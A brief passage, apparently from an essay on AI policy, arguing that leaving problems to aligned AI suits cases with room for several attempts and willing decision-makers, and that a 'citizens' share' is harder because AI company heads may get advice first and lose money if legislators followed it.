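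Leaving a problem to aligned AI therefore makes sense when there is time for several attempts and the people in charge also want to solve it, as with a disease or a badly designed payment system. The citizens' share is a harder case because the heads of AI companies may get the best advice first, and many of them would lose money if legislators followed it.
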